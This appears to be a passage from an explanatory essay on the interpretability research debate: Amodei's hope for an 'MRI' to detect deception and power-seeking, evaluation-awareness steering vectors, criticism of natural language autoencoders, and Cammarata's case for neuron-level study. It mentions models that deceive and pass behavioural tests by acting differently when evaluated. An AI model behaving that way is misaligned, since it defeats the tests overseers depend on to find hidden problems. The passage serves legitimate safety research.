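The strongest reason to want a complete account is that a deceptive model may pass every behavioural test. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared asking a model about its intentions to asking people whether they are terrorists. He hoped for something like an MRI scan that would be highly likely to reveal a wide range of problems, including deception, power-seeking and vulnerability to jailbreaks. In 2025 he expected this within five to ten years and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

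The new priorities are compatible with detecting most problems, which does not require decomposing the whole model. Showing that a model has no hidden problem is harder. Researchers can use a steering vector for evaluation awareness to find one reason to distrust a test, but not to rule out others.

Other defenders doubt that researchers can recognise important work in advance. One commenter on Google DeepMind's post asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the practical effects of their theories before developing them, and pursue only plans that would work within ten years. Google DeepMind accepts that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs and that part of the field should do it, but it expects that too many researchers will choose it because they find it appealing. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from small improvements.

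*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that the new standard is biased against understanding. Interpretability methods require the extra work of examining a model's internals but must still beat methods that don't, so only work that wins on the chosen measure survives. The essay counts natural language autoencoders as failures both as practical tools and as a way to understand models, since their explanations can include invented thoughts and don't show which part of an activation produced them. This is too harsh on their practical value, because they led researchers to the faulty training data that caused Claude to reply in the wrong language. The criticism is fair when the explanations are treated as an account of how the model works.

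Cammarata defends the fuller programme on different grounds, arguing that it looked unpromising because researchers wrongly believed networks were tangled. If most neurons are understandable even in the largest models, researchers can study the network directly and have AI agents run experiments at scale. Direct study would also avoid the reconstruction error of dictionaries, one of Google DeepMind's complaints. Self-repair and long agent transcripts would still be problems, and researchers would still have to explain how millions of neurons work together.
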